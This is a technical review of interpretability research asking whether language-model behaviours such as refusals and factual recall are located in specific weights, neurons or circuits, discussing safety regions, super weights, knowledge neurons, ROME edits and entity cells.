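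For such large changes, complete scores can be quite informative. Dhamdhere and colleagues tested conductance, their extension of integrated gradients to neurons, on an image classifier with 5,484 filters (groups of neurons that apply the same weights at different places in the image). When they removed the filters with the highest conductance, the network's answer changed after 3.7 removals on average, and only three of 100 images needed more than ten. Across filters, conductance correlated at 0.79 with the effect of removing each filter alone.

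The theorem and the two-neuron example are about what a network could contain. A transformer can implement $(a+b)/2$ as easily as $ab$, and if most of its neurons combined additively, adding up scores would do little harm. Chen and colleagues found plain sums in language models alongside both kinds of interaction. Only experiments on trained models can show how often the interactions are large enough to make a ranking misleading.

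## Reproducibility tests: do rankings of weights find the same region twice?

If a model's refusals are located in a particular set of weights, scoring the weights on a different sample of harmful requests should pick out the same set. Li and colleagues call this property convergent identifiability and list it as one of three requirements for a "safety region". The other two are reliability (changing the region changes how the model handles harmful requests) and locality (changing the region doesn't affect the model's other abilities). Earlier work had mostly checked reliability and locality to some extent, but not convergence.

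### Ten datasets, ten regions

Li and colleagues tested four published methods on models with 2 to 13 billion weights. SNIP and Wanda score single weights, and the region is the top-scoring 1% to 9% of weights in each matrix. SafeNeuron scores "neurons", which its developers define as single rows or columns of a matrix, including attention matrices. NLSR scores the changes that a round of safety training makes to the weights. SafeLayer looks for a run of consecutive layers.

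For each of the first three methods they assembled ten datasets of harmful requests on mixed topics, with 128 to 2,000 examples in each. One was the dataset from the method's original paper, and the other nine were samples from a public collection. This gave ten regions per model, and they measured the agreement by intersection over union:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|S_0 \cap S_1 \cap \dots \cap S_9|}{|S_0 \cup S_1 \cup \dots \cup S_9|}$$

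where $S_i$ is the set of weights (or neurons) found with dataset $i$. A value of 1 means ten identical regions. With only two regions of 100 weights each, of which they share 50, the value would be 50/150, or 0.33.

Li and colleagues then scored the same models on ordinary instructions, removed from each region anything that also ranked high on those instructions, and measured the overlap again.

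| Method | What it scores | Overlap of the ten regions | Overlap after the removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | single weights | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | single weights | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| SafeNeuron | rows or columns | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR | changes from safety training | 0.01–0.45 | 0.001–0.09 |

To judge these numbers we need to know what chance would produce. If each region were a random fraction $q$ of the weights, the expected overlap would be about

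$$\frac{q^{10}}{1-(1-q)^{10}}$$

which is $10^{-19}$ for $q = 1\%$ and $6 \times 10^{-11}$ for $q = 9\%$. Even random regions that each held half of all neurons would overlap at only 0.001. So every method in the table finds something that recurs.

The measure is also strict, since a weight missing from just one of the ten regions counts against the overlap. SNIP's overlap for the top 1% of weights in Llama 2 7B is 0.29. If the ten regions share a common core and no two regions share any other weights, the core makes up 80% of each region. If every weight outside the core is missing from only one region, the core makes up 31% of each. The true share lies somewhere between these figures. Li and colleagues describe their results as "low to moderate overlap", which covers both possibilities.

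However, most of the weights that recur are not specific to safety. For the top 1% of Wanda scores in the same model, the overlap is 0.57, and it drops to 0.31 when the top 1% for ordinary instructions are removed. If the ten regions cover 100 weights between them, 57 are in all ten. For the overlap to fall to 0.31, the removal must take at least 38 of those 57, and more if it takes any of the other 43. At least about two thirds of the weights found in all ten regions are therefore also among the most important for ordinary tasks. The same calculation for SafeNeuron, where the overlap drops from 0.62 to 0.16, gives at least 88%.

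We should expect Wanda in particular to find overlapping regions on different datasets, because the sizes of the weights don't change and a few inputs are large on almost any text. Random sets are therefore too weak a baseline for such a score. A better one would be the overlap between regions found on unrelated kinds of text.

Scoring neurons instead of weights did not by itself make the regions stable. On Llama 2 7B, SafeNeuron's overlap is within Wanda's range before the removal and well below it afterwards (0.16 against 0.27 to 0.35). This does not show that neurons are worse than weights, because the methods also differ in their formulas, datasets and region sizes. The comparison also does not test groups or circuits, because SafeNeuron scores each row or column separately.

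Li and colleagues easily reproduced the first stage of SafeLayer, which finds the depth at which a model's internal vectors for harmful and harmless requests begin to diverge. The pattern hardly changed across ten datasets. They could not reproduce the second stage, which is supposed to determine where the safety layers end. In Llama 2, it gave layers 16, 20, 24 and 29 as possible endpoints.

### What the low overlap could mean

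One reading is that no safety region exists, and Li and colleagues suggest that the machinery for refusals may be "distributed, dynamic, and input-dependent". Their best evidence is that the regions change with the text. With SafeNeuron on Llama 3 8B, the overlap (after removing neurons for ordinary tasks) fell by only 3.3% when the last dataset they added was another sample from the public collection, but by 23.7% when it was the original paper's dataset, whose content is slightly different. Sampling noise is therefore a minor problem compared with the choice of text.

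They also built datasets that each covered a single topic, such as drugs or cybercrime. For SNIP and Wanda, the more similar two topics were in meaning, the more their regions overlapped, with correlations of 0.51 to 0.77. These correlations are based on only five topics, which give ten pairs, and the one for SNIP on the smaller Llama 2 model could easily be due to chance. For SafeNeuron, with twelve topics, the correlation was weak (0.12 to 0.28).

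After Li and colleagues removed the top 9% of weights for ordinary instructions from regions containing 1% of the weights, SNIP's regions in Llama 2 7B still overlapped at 0.17 and Wanda's at 0.27. "No region" is therefore too strong a conclusion. The remaining overlap reflects something specific to these datasets, but it may not be the decision to refuse, because the examples pair the requests with refusals whose wording varies little.

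Li and colleagues note that a region could also exist without a sharp boundary, and their results fit this well. If a distinct region filled, say, 3% of the weights, we would expect overlap to peak near a 3% cut and then decline as larger cuts included less relevant weights. Instead, SNIP's overlap in Llama 2 7B rises steadily from 0.29 for the top 1% to 0.42 for the top 9%.

Alternatively, a region may exist that the methods are too weak to find. *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces another first-order score, which uses the slope of a safety rating instead of the slope of the loss. The weights this score ranked highest affected refusals much more than the same number of weights chosen by SNIP or Wanda, including on test sets not used in the scoring.

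The score used by Qi and colleagues also helped to preserve safety. When they trained Llama 3 8B on school-level maths and updated only the 10% of weights with the lowest scores, the rate at which it complied with harmful requests rose by 0.6 percentage points. With a random 10%, it rose by 11.1 points, and the gain in maths was about the same. So a method can improve on SNIP and Wanda while still scoring each weight separately. These results show that the choice of weights can have a large effect, but not that the chosen set is the only one that would have it.

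Selecting whole neurons can also have a large effect. *NeST* (Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a simple classifier in each layer to separate harmful from harmless prompts by their neuron activations, then keeps the neurons with unusually large classifier weights. A neuron that reliably detects harmful requests may not help produce the refusal, so the selection has to be tested by changing those neurons and observing how the model behaves.

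Behrouzi and colleagues cluster the selected neurons that respond to similar prompts and train one shared update per cluster, rather than treating the neurons as independent. They argue that separate updates could be unstable and uncoordinated. Across the text models they tested, this lowered the attack success rate from 44.5% to 1.1% while training about 400,000 parameters on average. Like Qi and colleagues' result, this concerns the effect of a selection, not whether other prompts would lead to the same selection.

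The remaining explanation is that many overlapping sets of weights are each sufficient for the behaviour. In the redundant pair of neurons from the previous section, either neuron is enough, so two rankings could each put a different one first and both be useful. Li and colleagues similarly suggest that other neurons might take over the function of a frozen region. They cite two groups who reported that freezing such regions preserves safe behaviour during later training, and Wei and colleagues, who found that it does not.

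This explanation seems the most likely, because it accounts for both the low overlap and the real effects that Wei and colleagues, among others, obtained with single regions. It could be tested directly by taking a region found with one dataset, measuring its effect on the behaviour in the other nine, and comparing that with the effects of the regions found there. If ten different regions had the same effect, the disagreement would matter little to an engineer who wants to change the behaviour, but no single region could be called the location of the behaviour. Li and colleagues leave the link between overlap and behaviour to future work, and stress that they do not dispute that the methods work in particular settings.

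### Does it help to score again after each cut?

Si and colleagues instead prune weights linked to unsafe answers. They divide each weight's Wanda score on unsafe answers by its score on safe ones, rescale the result within each component (a single weight matrix), and add up the highest scores to rank the components.

The comparison covers three ways of using the scores. The one-pass version removes 3% of the weights throughout the model in a single step. The greedy version repeatedly picks the component with the highest score and removes 10% of its weights, until 3% of the model's weights are gone. Beam search maintains five partly pruned models. At each step, it rescores each model's components, tries several further cuts, and keeps the five models that best retain safe answers and lose unsafe ones.

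| Mistral 7B | Unsafe answers | Utility (out of 10) | Refusals of harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 22.8% | 8.07 | 22.7% |
| One pass | 11.2% | 2.70 | 36.3% |
| Greedy | 1.67% | 6.96 | 46.0% |
| Beam search | 1.17% | 7.13 | 46.0% |

If the effects of cuts were additive, an early cut would not change the value of a later one, and rescoring the components would be pointless. But the large gap between one-pass and greedy pruning is not clear evidence of interactions, because the greedy version achieves nearly all of the improvement even though Si and colleagues say it "ignores nonlinear interdependencies among components". Beam search, which does take earlier cuts into account, adds very little, and its 95% confidence interval for unsafe answers (0.33% to 2.33%) includes the greedy result.

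The gap may have simpler causes than interactions. One-pass pruning cuts every component, while beam search cut only 27 in this model, 18 of them attention output matrices and 9 the second matrix of an MLP. Si and colleagues also chose the final pruned model by checking unsafe answers and utility on separate data, and a step-by-step method produces many candidates to choose from. Beam search also has an advantage over greedy pruning because it tries more options and measures the results. Isolating the role of interactions would require cutting the same 27 components by the same amount in a single pass, using only the original scores, and the paper does not include this comparison.

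The choice of components was at least consistent across Mistral models with 7, 12 and 23 billion weights. About two thirds of the cuts fell on attention output matrices and the rest on the second MLP matrix. As with the first stage of SafeLayer, the coarse result repeats better than the fine one. The choice of individual weights within an attention output matrix is less meaningful, because we can rotate the matrix's inputs without changing what the head does.

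The selected weights were also less specific to unsafe answers than the first column of the table suggests. After pruning, Mistral 7B refused twice as many harmless prompts. Results varied with the sample text too. The rate of unsafe answers was 2.17% when Si and colleagues scored the weights on 32 groups of example answers, and 7.00% when they used 256 groups. They acknowledge that their attribution is "static, token-level" and may miss broader cues in the meaning or context of a request.

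### One weight that a model cannot do without

Li and colleagues and Si and colleagues both looked for large sets of weights. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that setting a single weight to zero in the original 7-billion-weight LLaMA leaves it unable to produce sensible text. This is the strongest counterexample to the claim that single weights are the wrong unit.

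| LLaMA 7B | Average accuracy on seven tests | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 70.1% | 5.67 |
| Without the super weight | 35.1% | 1,211 |
| Without the 7,000 other largest weights | 69.2% | 6.08 |

The super weight is in the third layer and connects the output of one MLP neuron to one entry of the residual stream. It is not the largest weight in the model. Most of the models Yu and colleagues examined have at most three such weights, and Microsoft's Phi-3-mini has the most, with six. Training a base model to follow instructions does not change their positions.

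Yu and colleagues find super weights by running one prompt and looking for a neuron with an unusually large activation that produces an unusually large output. That output is approximately the activation times a single weight. Wanda multiplies nearly the same two quantities, so it should rank a super weight very highly, and scoring each weight separately gives the right answer in this case.

A score based on slopes may do worse. Yu and colleagues found that multiplying the weight by some factor above 1 slightly improved accuracy, while setting it to zero severely damaged the model. The effect of small changes near the trained value therefore poorly predicts the effect of removal, as in the capped network described earlier.

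*Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) confirmed the collapse in five models. In OLMo-1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, zeroing two weights raised perplexity from 13 to 47,951. In Mistral 7B, zeroing one weight raised it to infinity. The damage is more visible on some tests than on others. OLMo-7B's perplexity rose from 9.6 to 42,024, but its accuracy on a set of multiple-choice science questions fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%.

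They also conclude that the phenomenon is not universal, because zeroing two weights in each of five other models, including Llama 3.1 8B, had no effect. That conclusion does not follow, because they picked those weights by magnitude, which Yu and colleagues had already shown does not identify super weights. The result does show that magnitude is a bad score. Removing the largest weights in the Qwen model they tested had no effect, even though those weights are bigger than the largest ones in OLMo-1B.

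Super weights are highly reproducible. Subramanian and colleagues ran 1,000 passages of Wikipedia text through OLMo-1B and recorded which weights produced the largest spikes. Of the 58 positions that appeared at least once, nine appeared every time. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* identifies a related concentration, in which a very small number of experts play a pivotal role.

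### Why an indispensable weight need not be where a behaviour is computed

By the criteria of Li and colleagues, a super weight is reliable and convergently identifiable, but not local. Removing it damages performance on science questions, sentence completion and common-sense reasoning, so we can't use its importance to locate any one of these abilities in the model.

In an example from Yu and colleagues, the intact model is given "Summer is hot. Winter is" and predicts "cold" with a probability of 81.4%. Without the super weight, its top prediction is "the", at 9.0%. More generally, removing the weight makes very common tokens more likely, by a factor of about two for "the", five for a full stop and ten for a comma. Because the effect is so general, the loss of "cold" is poor evidence that the weight stores the fact that winters are cold.

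*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) explains what such weights do. In Llama 2 7B, the MLP in the second layer adds enormous values to a few entries of the residual stream for only a few tokens. These values stay through the middle layers until an MLP near the end cancels them by adding almost exactly the opposite values.

The spike affects everything in between because the model rescales the stream before each stage. Suppose a token's vector has 4,096 entries, each of size 1, so its length is 64. RMSNorm rescales vectors of this size to a length of 64, so it leaves this one unchanged. If one entry is instead 1,000, the length is about 1,002, and rescaling reduces the large entry to about 64 and every other entry to about 0.06. This removes almost everything that distinguished the token from others, so later layers receive nearly the same vector whatever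 the text. Sun, Canziani and colleagues say that these near-constant vectors act as "implicit parameters" of the model.

An attention head's proportions must sum to one, so it has to attend to something. Many heads attend to a token with a constant vector, which moves little information. Researchers call such tokens attention sinks. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) reports that in Llama 3 8B, removing what the first MLP adds to the residual stream at the first token prevents sinks from forming at any depth. Deleting a super weight therefore changes the conditions under which hundreds of heads operate, and the behaviours that depend on those heads fail too.

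Losing the spike explains only part of the damage. When Yu and colleagues deleted the super weight but restored the spike, average accuracy rose from 35% to 50%, recovering about 42% of the loss. That figure is rough, because for two of the seven tests their table lists a restored score identical to the original to two decimal places, which may be a mistake. The weight also writes to the same entry of the stream for every other token, which may explain some of the remaining loss.

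Even the spike depends on many weights. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the neurons responsible have two reading vectors that point in nearly the same direction. Each neuron multiplies the two readings together, so its activation grows with the square of how well the input matches that direction. In Llama 2 7B, the two vectors contain 8,192 weights per neuron, and the very large writing weight passes on the result. Deleting the writing weight blocks that result. Deleting any single reading weight would probably do little, although the reading weights together are just as necessary.

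Sun, Canziani and colleagues report that changes to a model's design can suppress either the spikes or the sinks without making the model worse at language modelling. A super weight is essential to the particular trained model that contains it, but another model can have the same abilities without one.

Subramanian and colleagues also tested whether they could improve the model by training only these weights. OLMo-1B answered 60.7% of the science questions correctly before training. When they trained only the 100 to 8,192 weights selected as super weights and froze the rest, accuracy dropped to about 25%, which is chance. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same matrices instead raised accuracy to 64.2%, and a coordinated update to whole matrices raised it to 68.8%, though they ran each of these two comparisons only once. They argue that the rest of the network depends on the super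 weights' current values, so changing those weights alone breaks relations that a coordinated update preserves.

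## Case studies of factual recall: are facts stored in a few neurons?

A super weight matters to almost everything a model does. Recalling a single fact, such as that Dublin is the capital of Ireland, is a very narrow behaviour by comparison. It has a right answer, and we can ask for it in many wordings. If any behaviour has a small, specific location in a model, factual recall is a good candidate, and several groups have tested in detail whether it does.

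### How knowledge neurons became the model case

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for facts in BERT, an early Google model that fills in blanks in sentences. Their version had 12 layers with 3,072 neurons each. They used 27,738 facts, with about nine wordings for each relation (such as "capital of").

Dai and colleagues scored each neuron with integrated gradients, moving only that neuron's activation from zero to its normal value and approximating the integral in 20 steps. Because only one neuron changes at a time, the integral equals the probability that the right answer loses when we zero that neuron alone. So the method ranks neurons by their separate effects, and a neuron with a perfect backup scores zero, like each neuron in the redundant pair described earlier.

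For each wording, they kept the neurons that scored at least a fifth of the maximum. They then kept only those that recurred in most wordings of the same fact, to filter out neurons that respond to grammar or particular words. This left an average of 4.13 "knowledge neurons" per fact. The number is small partly because they adjusted the filter for each relation until the average fell between two and five.

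Zeroing a fact's knowledge neurons lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. These changes are relative, so a 29% drop would take a probability of 0.60 to about 0.43, which is often still high enough for the right answer to rank first. Changing neurons chosen only for high activation had almost no effect. The knowledge neurons were also fairly specific. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 of them on average, while two facts with different relations shared 0.09.

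Dai and colleagues then edited facts. They subtracted the vector for the old answer from each knowledge neuron's writing weights and added eight times the vector for a new one. The new answer became the model's top prediction in 34.4% of cases, compared with 0% when they edited the same number of random neurons. They also erased whole relations by zeroing the writing weights of 20 neurons. Erasing places of birth roughly doubled perplexity on that relation and raised perplexity on other relations by 1.1%.

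This became the standard example of localisation because it had a score, a short list of neurons and an intervention that changed the model's answers. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) also treated MLPs as a memory in ROME, a method that rewrites a fact by changing one MLP matrix in a middle layer. *Knowing Bias, Doing Better* (2026) still uses the original attribution method to pick neurons that hold a model's knowledge about social bias. Dai and colleagues called their studies preliminary and noted that interactions between knowledge neurons remained under-explored.

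### Asking for the same fact in other words

The filter for recurring neurons hides how much the neurons vary between wordings. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, measured this variation in GPT-2, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. They identified neurons separately for each wording of a fact, then computed the share of all these neurons that appeared for at least two wordings. This test is lenient because a neuron can be missing for most wordings and still count.

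They called a fact inconsistent if its share fell below a fixed threshold. Under all three localisation methods, including Dai and colleagues' own, 42% of facts in GPT-2 were inconsistent, 55% in Llama 2 and 77% in Llama 3. These percentages depend on the threshold, so the average shares are more informative. With Dai and colleagues' method, the average share in Llama 3 was 3% for inconsistent facts and only 16% for consistent ones.

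Low overlap could just mean that the scores are noisy. The three methods agree, but they are closely related, so their agreement doesn't rule this out. Chen, Cao and colleagues therefore also tried to erase facts by zeroing the weights of the chosen neurons. The table gives their results for Llama 3 8B, with success scored from 0 to 1.

| Facts and neurons erased | Success on the original wording | Success on other wordings | Rise in perplexity |
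|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent facts, neurons for one wording | 0.28 | 0.30 | 4% |
| Inconsistent facts, neurons for one wording | 0.34 | 0.04 | 5% |
| Inconsistent facts, neurons for all wordings | 0.36 | 0.40 | 105% |
| Inconsistent facts, neurons with high and stable scores | 0.34 | 0.30 | 9% |

For an inconsistent fact, erasing the neurons for one wording barely affects the model's answers to other wordings. The neurons therefore affect how the model responds to a particular question. Erasing the neurons for every wording removes more of the fact but also causes general damage to the model.

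The result in the last row supports localisation more than the paper's title suggests. Chen, Cao and colleagues took each neuron's average score across wordings, subtracted a penalty for variation, and kept the highest-scoring neurons. This selection recovered most of the effect on other wordings with little damage. So some neurons matter across wordings even for inconsistent facts, and a better way of scoring neurons individually can find them.

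They also studied what determines which neurons respond. When they weakened the strongest attention links in a prompt, the activations of that prompt's knowledge neurons fell markedly, as did the probability of the right answer. The activations of neurons for other wordings and of random neurons changed little. Strengthening the links had a much smaller effect, which they interpret as a sign that attention selects neurons rather than storing the fact. At the least, a list of MLP neurons omits part of what the model needs to use them.

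### Do broad abilities have more stable locations than facts?

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Capability Localization*, repeated the rewording test with 1,000 facts, each worded five ways, in GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights. On average, Dai and colleagues' method selected about 15 neurons per wording, and the sets for two wordings overlapped by 37.3%. Huang and colleagues conclude that individual facts cannot be localised. This conclusion is too strong, because two random sets of 15 neurons from a model of this size would almost never share one.

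The comparison with random neurons raises more doubt about the method. Doubling the activations of the located neurons raised the probability of the right answer in 85.1% of cases, compared with 72.3% for random neurons. Zeroing the located neurons lowered the probability in 72.4% of cases, compared with 82.6% for random neurons. These figures reflect only the direction of each change, so the located neurons may still have had much larger effects. But a change in the expected direction is weak evidence that the method has found where a fact is stored.

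Huang and colleagues then averaged the neuron scores over a whole dataset and kept the neurons with extreme scores, which they call commonality neurons. They split GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, into two halves and located the neurons separately using each half. In Llama 2 7B, the two sets of neurons overlapped by 96.4% and contained about 0.14% of the model's MLP neurons. On a task of recognising emotions in text, erasing that task's commonality neurons cut accuracy from 17.6% to 3.4%, while erasing random neurons left it at 17.5%.

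Some of the gap between 37% and 96% is expected because averages over hundreds of examples vary less than scores from a single sentence. The two halves of a dataset would agree better even if the neurons were no more localised. A fairer comparison would average the scores for one fact over hundreds of wordings.

The commonality neurons are also less task-specific than their stability suggests. Erasing the GSM8K neurons lowered accuracy on film reviews by 37 points, and erasing the emotion neurons lowered it by 36. Maths problems and film reviews share little beyond requiring the model to read English and answer in a set format. As with the safety regions discussed earlier, many of the neurons that recur across samples seem to be used in many tasks. The selection still depends partly on the type of task, since the neurons for GSM8K and a second maths dataset overlapped by 92%, compared with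 15% for GSM8K and code.

### Facts or patterns of words?

Even if some neurons reliably affect an answer, they might not represent a fact about the world. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, applied Dai and colleagues' method to a rule of grammar, the agreement between "this", "that", "these" and "those" and the noun that follows. In BERT, the method found one neuron for the plural and another for the singular. The plural neuron appeared for every pair of "these" or "those" with a noun, and the singular neuron appeared for 93% of pairs with "this" and 75% of pairs with "that".

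Zeroing the plural neuron made many other plural words less likely, including "both", "several" and "various", which were not part of the search. It also lowered the probability of "scattered", which is not grammatically plural ("scattered rioting" is correct English) but usually occurs with plural nouns. Niu and colleagues conclude that the neuron tracks which words tend to occur together, and that MLPs store "token expression patterns" instead of knowledge.

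This result partly supports localisation, since a single neuron affected a whole family of words in a way that makes linguistic sense. But zeroing the neuron rarely changed the model's choice. Accuracy fell from 100% to 94.8% on the same grammar test, and fell less on related tests. A model can therefore still produce a behaviour without the neuron that scores highest for it.

Niu and colleagues also cite tests in which edits to knowledge neurons succeeded in only 1.7% to 47.9% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. In their own tests, ROME succeeded in over 96% of cases, but its effect depended on the wording of the prompt. After they changed the capital of Canada to Rome in GPT-2 XL, the model completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome" but still wrote that Ottawa is the capital of Canada when the sentence began with "Ottawa". A model edited to recommend a lawyer for a toothache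 still recommended a dentist for tooth pain.

These failures show that the edits did not replace a single stored fact on which all the model's answers depend. The model might still store facts but hold "Canada's capital is Ottawa" and "Ottawa is Canada's capital" in separate places, so an edit could change one and leave the other. That would still count against the idea that four neurons contain the fact.

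### Is the located layer the best one to edit?

Researchers often support a claim about where a model stores a fact by changing that part of the model and observing that its behaviour changes. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this reasoning in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly. They worked with whole layers, so their results are only indirect evidence about the neurons that Dai and colleagues studied.

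To locate each fact, they used causal tracing, the method Meng and colleagues had used to choose a layer for ROME. Causal tracing first adds noise to the vectors for the subject of the sentence until the model can no longer answer. For "The Space Needle is in the city of", the noise reduces the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. The method then copies in the MLP outputs that a few neighbouring layers produced in a run without noise, and measures how much of the probability returns. Layers whose outputs restore the answer carry information about it.

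Hase and colleagues used ROME to edit the same facts at nine different layers. They tested whether edits succeed best in the layers that tracing picks out, as they should if a fact is best edited where it is stored. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between tracing results and edit success was −0.13, and in most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results increased this to 94.8%.

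ROME achieved at least 96% of the possible change at every layer tested except the last, so tracing had little variation to explain. But tracing also explained little for other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all methods and goals, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, and some of them happen to. Because every layer adds to the same residual stream, an edit in one can override what others contribute. A successful edit at layer 6 therefore doesn't show that the fact was stored there, since an edit at layer 17 would have worked nearly as well. They still consider causal tracing informative, but about a different question, namely which internal vectors carry the information while the model runs.

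### Knowledge circuits

If attention determines which neurons respond, a description of factual recall has to include attention heads. In *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) searched GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, for circuits whose nodes are attention heads and whole MLP layers. They set the signal along each connection between nodes to zero, one connection at a time, and discarded the connection if the probability of the right answer barely fell.

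In the main example, the model completes "The official language of France is" with "French". One head in layer 14 attends to the word "language" and writes vectors associated with languages in general. Another head in the same layer attends to "France" and brings information from that position to the end of the sentence, and its output already points towards "French". The MLP in layer 17 receives both outputs, and after it "French" is the top prediction. Heads in layers 18 and 20 then raise its probability further.

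The first of the two heads in layer 14 supplies some of the information that the question is about languages, and the second supplies some of the information about which country is involved. The MLP combines the two, so neither head is a good candidate for where the fact is stored. The unit claim predicts this division of roles.

Circuits with less than 10% of the model's connections kept much of its performance. On the facts used to find them, the circuits placed the right answer among the top ten predictions 73% of the time, compared with 98% for the full model. On other facts with the same relation, the circuits scored 47% and the full model 44%, while random circuits of the same size scored zero.

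But results vary a lot between relations. The circuit for a country's language scored 75% on new facts, while the full model scored only 16%. Yao and colleagues suggest that other parts of the model added noise. But a circuit that promoted the names of common languages, whatever the country, would also do well on a top-ten test. When Huang and colleagues required the right answer to come first, knowledge circuits in GPT-J succeeded only 12.3% of the time. The circuits also varied more with wording than knowledge neurons did, overlapping by only 7.2%. Circuits add necessary parts to the explanation that neurons leave out, but so far they have not given a more stable location for facts.

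A circuit whose nodes are whole MLP layers also doesn't show how many neurons in each layer matter. In the French example, anywhere from four to four thousand of the 4,096 neurons in layer 17's MLP could matter.

Yao and colleagues also used circuits to examine what edits do, by editing a fact so that its answer became "Intel". Before the edit, a head in layer 15 copied the word "controller" from the prompt. After a ROME edit, the same head carried "Intel" instead, because the edit had added that information at the position the head reads. The edited model also output "Intel" when asked who created Windows Server. Yao and colleagues suggest that edits may add a signal to the circuit and leave the original storage unchanged, which would explain why Hase and colleagues could edit successfully in so many layers.

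### Twenty-seven neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 Small

*Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) describes one MLP in detail and then checks which of its neurons the knowledge-neuron method selects. The MLP is the last of 12 in GPT-2 Small, a model with 124 million weights, and it has 3,072 neurons.

Balogh first recorded the layer's activations on 512,000 tokens of Wikipedia text and identified 27 neurons whose behaviour is easy to describe. Seven of them are active on most tokens, and the number active varies with how predictable the text is. On average, the layer raises the probability of the correct next token by 0.187 when none of the seven is active and lowers it by 0.020 when all of them are. The other 20 form what Balogh calls an exception handler. Five of these push the prediction towards very common words such as "the", "in" and "and", ten mostly suppress wrong candidates, and five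 respond to boundaries such as paragraph breaks.

Zeroing these three subgroups separately changes perplexity by +0.2%, +1.3% and −0.3%, for a total of +1.2%. Zeroing all 20 neurons together raises it by 2.1%, so the effects are not additive, though both totals are small.

Next, Balogh applied the integrated-gradients score to 20 factual prompts and took the 20 highest-ranked neurons in the layer for each. On average, 7.3 of them belonged to the group of 27, compared with 0.18 expected from random selection. Nearly all of the overlap came from eight neurons, each of which appeared for 16 to 19 of the 20 prompts. If one of these neurons stored a specific fact, such as the capital of France, it should not rank just as highly for an unrelated one, such as the chemical symbol for gold.

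Balogh then zeroed the top 20 neurons for each prompt. The answer's probability rose by 8.0 percentage points on average, though it should have fallen if those neurons stored the answer. It rose for 17 prompts, by up to 24.3 points, hardly changed for two, and fell by 2.1 points for one. Ablating attention heads lowered the probability by 1.4 points. Balogh also copied the activations of the top 20 neurons from a prompt about one country's capital into a prompt about another's. None of the five attempts transferred the answer, and its probability changed by less than 0.02 points.

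According to Balogh, attention brings the answer into the residual stream before the last MLP runs, and these neurons regulate how strongly the model predicts it. Balogh calls this routing and compares the neurons to highway signs, which can send traffic to the wrong city if changed but do not contain the city.

### Influencing an answer and storing it

Attribution scores measure a part of the model's influence on an answer, meaning that changing the part changes the answer's probability. This is different from storing the answer, which means that the part's own weights supply the link between question and answer, such as the link from France to Paris.

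A neuron can influence the probability of a correct answer without storing the fact. Suppose that only "Paris" and "the" are possible next words, and that attention has given them logits of 2 and 1. The probability of "Paris" is then 73%. A neuron in the last layer adds 1 to the logit for "the", which brings both words to 50%. Removing this neuron raises the probability of "Paris" by 23 points. It would have the same influence if the right answer were "Berlin", because its weights affect only the logit for "the".

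The neuron in this example lowers the probability of the right answer, so Dai and colleagues' score for it is negative, and their method would never select it. Balogh's experiment may have selected neurons like it, since Balogh does not specify whether the ranking kept the sign of the scores. If the ranking used size alone, the 8-point rise is easy to explain and is little evidence about neurons with high positive scores. If it kept the sign, then 20 neurons that each help the right answer individually hurt it together, which would be a remarkable interaction.

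Balogh's experiment has other limits. It takes 20 neurons per prompt without checking whether they recur across different wordings, whereas Dai and colleagues kept about four. Nearly 13 of the 20 were outside the routing group, and some of those could still be specific to a fact. In BERT, neurons for different relations hardly overlapped, so the highway-sign interpretation fits the original results less well, and Balogh leaves open whether it applies to them. The experiment also covers only the last layer of one small model, whereas ROME edits middle layers, where earlier research found that MLPs do promote correct answers. The experiment does show that a neuron can have a high attribution score while playing the same role for nearly every fact.

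### The best case for localisation

Defenders of localisation can reply that editing a few neurons sometimes changes the fact a model recalls. Dai and colleagues edited about four neurons, and the model gave the new answer in a third of cases, while editing random neurons never produced it.

This shows that editing a handful of neurons can be enough to control an answer and that the choice of neurons matters, but not that those neurons held the old answer. The edit writes a large vector for the new answer into each neuron, and the model multiplies that vector by the neuron's activation. Many randomly chosen neurons are probably almost inactive on any given prompt, so editing them has little effect. A stricter control would edit neurons that are equally active on the prompt but have low attribution scores.

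The strongest recent evidence comes from *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*. In this paper, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons that represent a person or place regardless of what is asked about it. For each of 200 well-known names, they selected the neuron that activated most strongly and consistently across prompts about that name. In Qwen2.5-7B, 99% of these "entity cells" were in the first six layers. The neuron for Barack Obama also ranked first for most misspellings of his name, and the one for Paris ranked first in several languages.

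Yona and colleagues reversed the sign of a neuron's activation and increased its size up to threefold, which is a stronger intervention than zeroing it. When they did this to Obama's neuron, the normalised recall score for facts about him fell from 1.0 to 0.12, while the score for facts about Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed this kind of test. The researchers then replaced the name in a question with "X", gave that position the average vector for all names, and switched on only the neuron for the missing name. The right answer was among the model's top five predictions for 63.3% of the questions it could answer when it saw the name. This figure was 1.8% when they switched on no neuron or one for a different name.

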